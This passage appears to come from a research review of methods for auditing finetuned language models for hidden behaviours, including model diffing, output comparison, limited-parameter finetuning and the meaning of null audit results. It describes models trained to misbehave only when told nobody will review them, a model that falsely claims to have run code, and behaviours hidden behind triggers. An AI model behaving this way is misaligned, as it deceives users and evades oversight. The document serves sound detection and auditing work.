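Grading was also inconsistent. Two answers to questions about travel in Morocco recommended modest clothing "especially for women", and the same judge counted one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. An auditor who already suspected the habit and had access to logits could avoid some of this by measuring how much more likely the finetuned model is than the original model to produce "As a woman" at the same point in the same answer.

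Kempf and colleagues also tried log-probabilities, though on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and not on the Gemma model. They looked for positions in generated answers with a high value of

KL divergence / (entropy under model 1 + entropy under model 2)

and sampled continuations from there. The differences were mostly in formatting, such as whether a heading used symbols or bold type. The formula probably contributed to this. Dividing by entropy favours positions where each model is almost certain of a different token, which is typical of a fixed formatting habit. A change of attitude, which a model can express in many ways, tends to occur where entropy is high.

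*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports a similar failure, in which agents found real differences between a model organism and its base but not the secret behaviour. The post attributes the failure to the organism. The Gemma case makes that plausible, but the same explanation could excuse any failed audit unless it is backed by evidence of how often the organism shows its behaviour on the prompts the agents used.

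### Retraining a small part of the model

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a behaviour by measuring how easily the model learns it. They finetune the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but update only a small, randomly chosen share of the parameters. A model that already shows the behaviour in response to a trigger should need less training to show it without the trigger.

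A toy example shows how further training can reveal a hidden behaviour when two models' outputs are identical. The strength of the behaviour is the product of two parameters, a gate and a skill. Without the trigger, the gate is 0 in both models, so neither shows the behaviour. But the skill is 1 in the model with the hidden behaviour and 0.1 in the control. Training that raises only the gate to 0.5 produces a strength of 0.5 in the first model and 0.05 in the control. If training can also raise the skill, the behaviour becomes as strong in the control.

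Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. One version, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers under that prompt. They also trained five controls on the same prompts with good answers. They then tried ten attacks, which either supplied the start of the answer or made the model speak as a different character. Under these attacks, the models trained to misbehave and the controls showed the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates.

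Limited finetuning, which used 450 examples of the behaviour without the trigger and updated 5% of the parameters, separated all five pairs. For most behaviours, the gap was widest when 3% to 10% of the parameters were updated. Neither model learned the behaviour when too few were updated, and both learned it when too many were. Without controls, the researchers could still identify the right behaviour for four of the five models by trying all five datasets on each.

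To compare behaviours that differ in difficulty, they divide the score after limited training by the score after full training:

recovered elicitability = score with a share p of the parameters / score with all of them

This was 0.64 at 5% of the parameters for a Qwen3.6 model known to falsely claim that it had run code. It was 0.00 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive prompt search had found in the model.

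The method also separated seven AuditBench models from their base, Qwen3-14B. All seven were trained on chats and then with KTO, the combination that was hardest to audit among the Llama models. The examples showed only behaviour related to what was planted. When the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI laws, the examples dismissed internal safety checks. But the researchers had chosen models that clearly showed their planted behaviour. The method also requires the user to have a suspicion to test, which the AuditBench agents didn't have.

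Kane and colleagues didn't measure error rates or compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger. Each run on the 8-billion-parameter models averaged about 18 minutes on one GPU, but an auditor needs a separate set of runs for every suspected behaviour.

### Outputs or activations?

The tools differ most in the access they require. The results in this table come from different models and graders:

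| Method | Access | Work in the main tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations of both models | 50,000 token positions, plus steered answers | At least the broad subject for 91% of 33 organisms |
| Diff Mining | Full logits of both | 30,000 token positions | Better than ADL at every dilution, for one subject and one small model |
| Contrastive Decoding Diffing | Full logits of both | 50 texts of up to 300 tokens | At least 4 out of 5 on 16 of 20 false-fact models |
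| Language model comparing answers | Text from both | 1,000 answers from each | Found risky advice, missed the assumption about gender |
| Text completion with a helper model | Text from the finetuned model | 20 or 100 openings per request | Named the behaviour in 58% of AuditBench runs |
| Limited-parameter finetuning | Permission to train the models | Several training runs per behaviour | Separated 12 organisms from controls, given examples |

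The 91% for ADL and the 58% for text completion aren't comparable. The ADL figure counts a description as correct even if it gets only the general subject right, and the models tested hadn't been trained to avoid confessing. The text completion figure comes from AuditBench, which requires the specific behaviour but allows ten guesses, and which used a weaker model as the investigator.

The comparison between Diff Mining and ADL is fairer, because it used the same models, agent and grading rubric. Three of Diff Mining's four authors had also worked on ADL, so they had little reason to set ADL up badly. Contrastive Decoding Diffing also beat ADL on a shared set of models. The evidence suggests that, for planted facts, comparing outputs works better than ADL's use of activations, and processing text takes a similar amount of compute. A developer can also provide logits without handing over the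 weights.

For triggered behaviour, the ranking of methods may be reversed. Comparing outputs on text without the trigger has a hard limit that limited finetuning and methods that use the weights do not have. There is too little evidence to say which of those works best, because they were tested on different models and the tests of limited finetuning also supplied helpful examples.

### What a null result means

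A null result applies only to the kind of prompts the auditor tested. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produces a certain behaviour, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such prompts would, as long as the grader recognises the behaviour. Kempf and colleagues' null result was accurate for WildChat, where the two Gemma models made the assumption at about the same rate, but it would have been wrong for questions about wedding clothes.

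A null result is also stronger evidence when the method detects a larger share of hidden behaviours. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% chance that the model has a hidden behaviour, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 87% of such behaviours, as the best tool did on the easiest AuditBench models, a null result lowers the chance to about 1.5%. If it finds 22%, the average on the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%.

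Running more methods helps less if they share a weakness. Two methods that each miss half of all behaviours would together miss only a quarter if their failures were independent. But every method that compares outputs on ordinary text will miss a behaviour with a well-hidden trigger, so a second such method may find nothing new.

The auditor can estimate the miss rate by planting behaviours in copies of the same base model and running the same audit on them. The planted behaviours should match the suspected one in how much other training data is mixed in, whether they need a trigger, and whether the model has learned to conceal them. A useful report would state the behaviour, the kinds of text tested and the miss rate, such as "We found no sign of political bias in 10,000 English customer-service chats, using a procedure that caught 17 of 20 planted biases."
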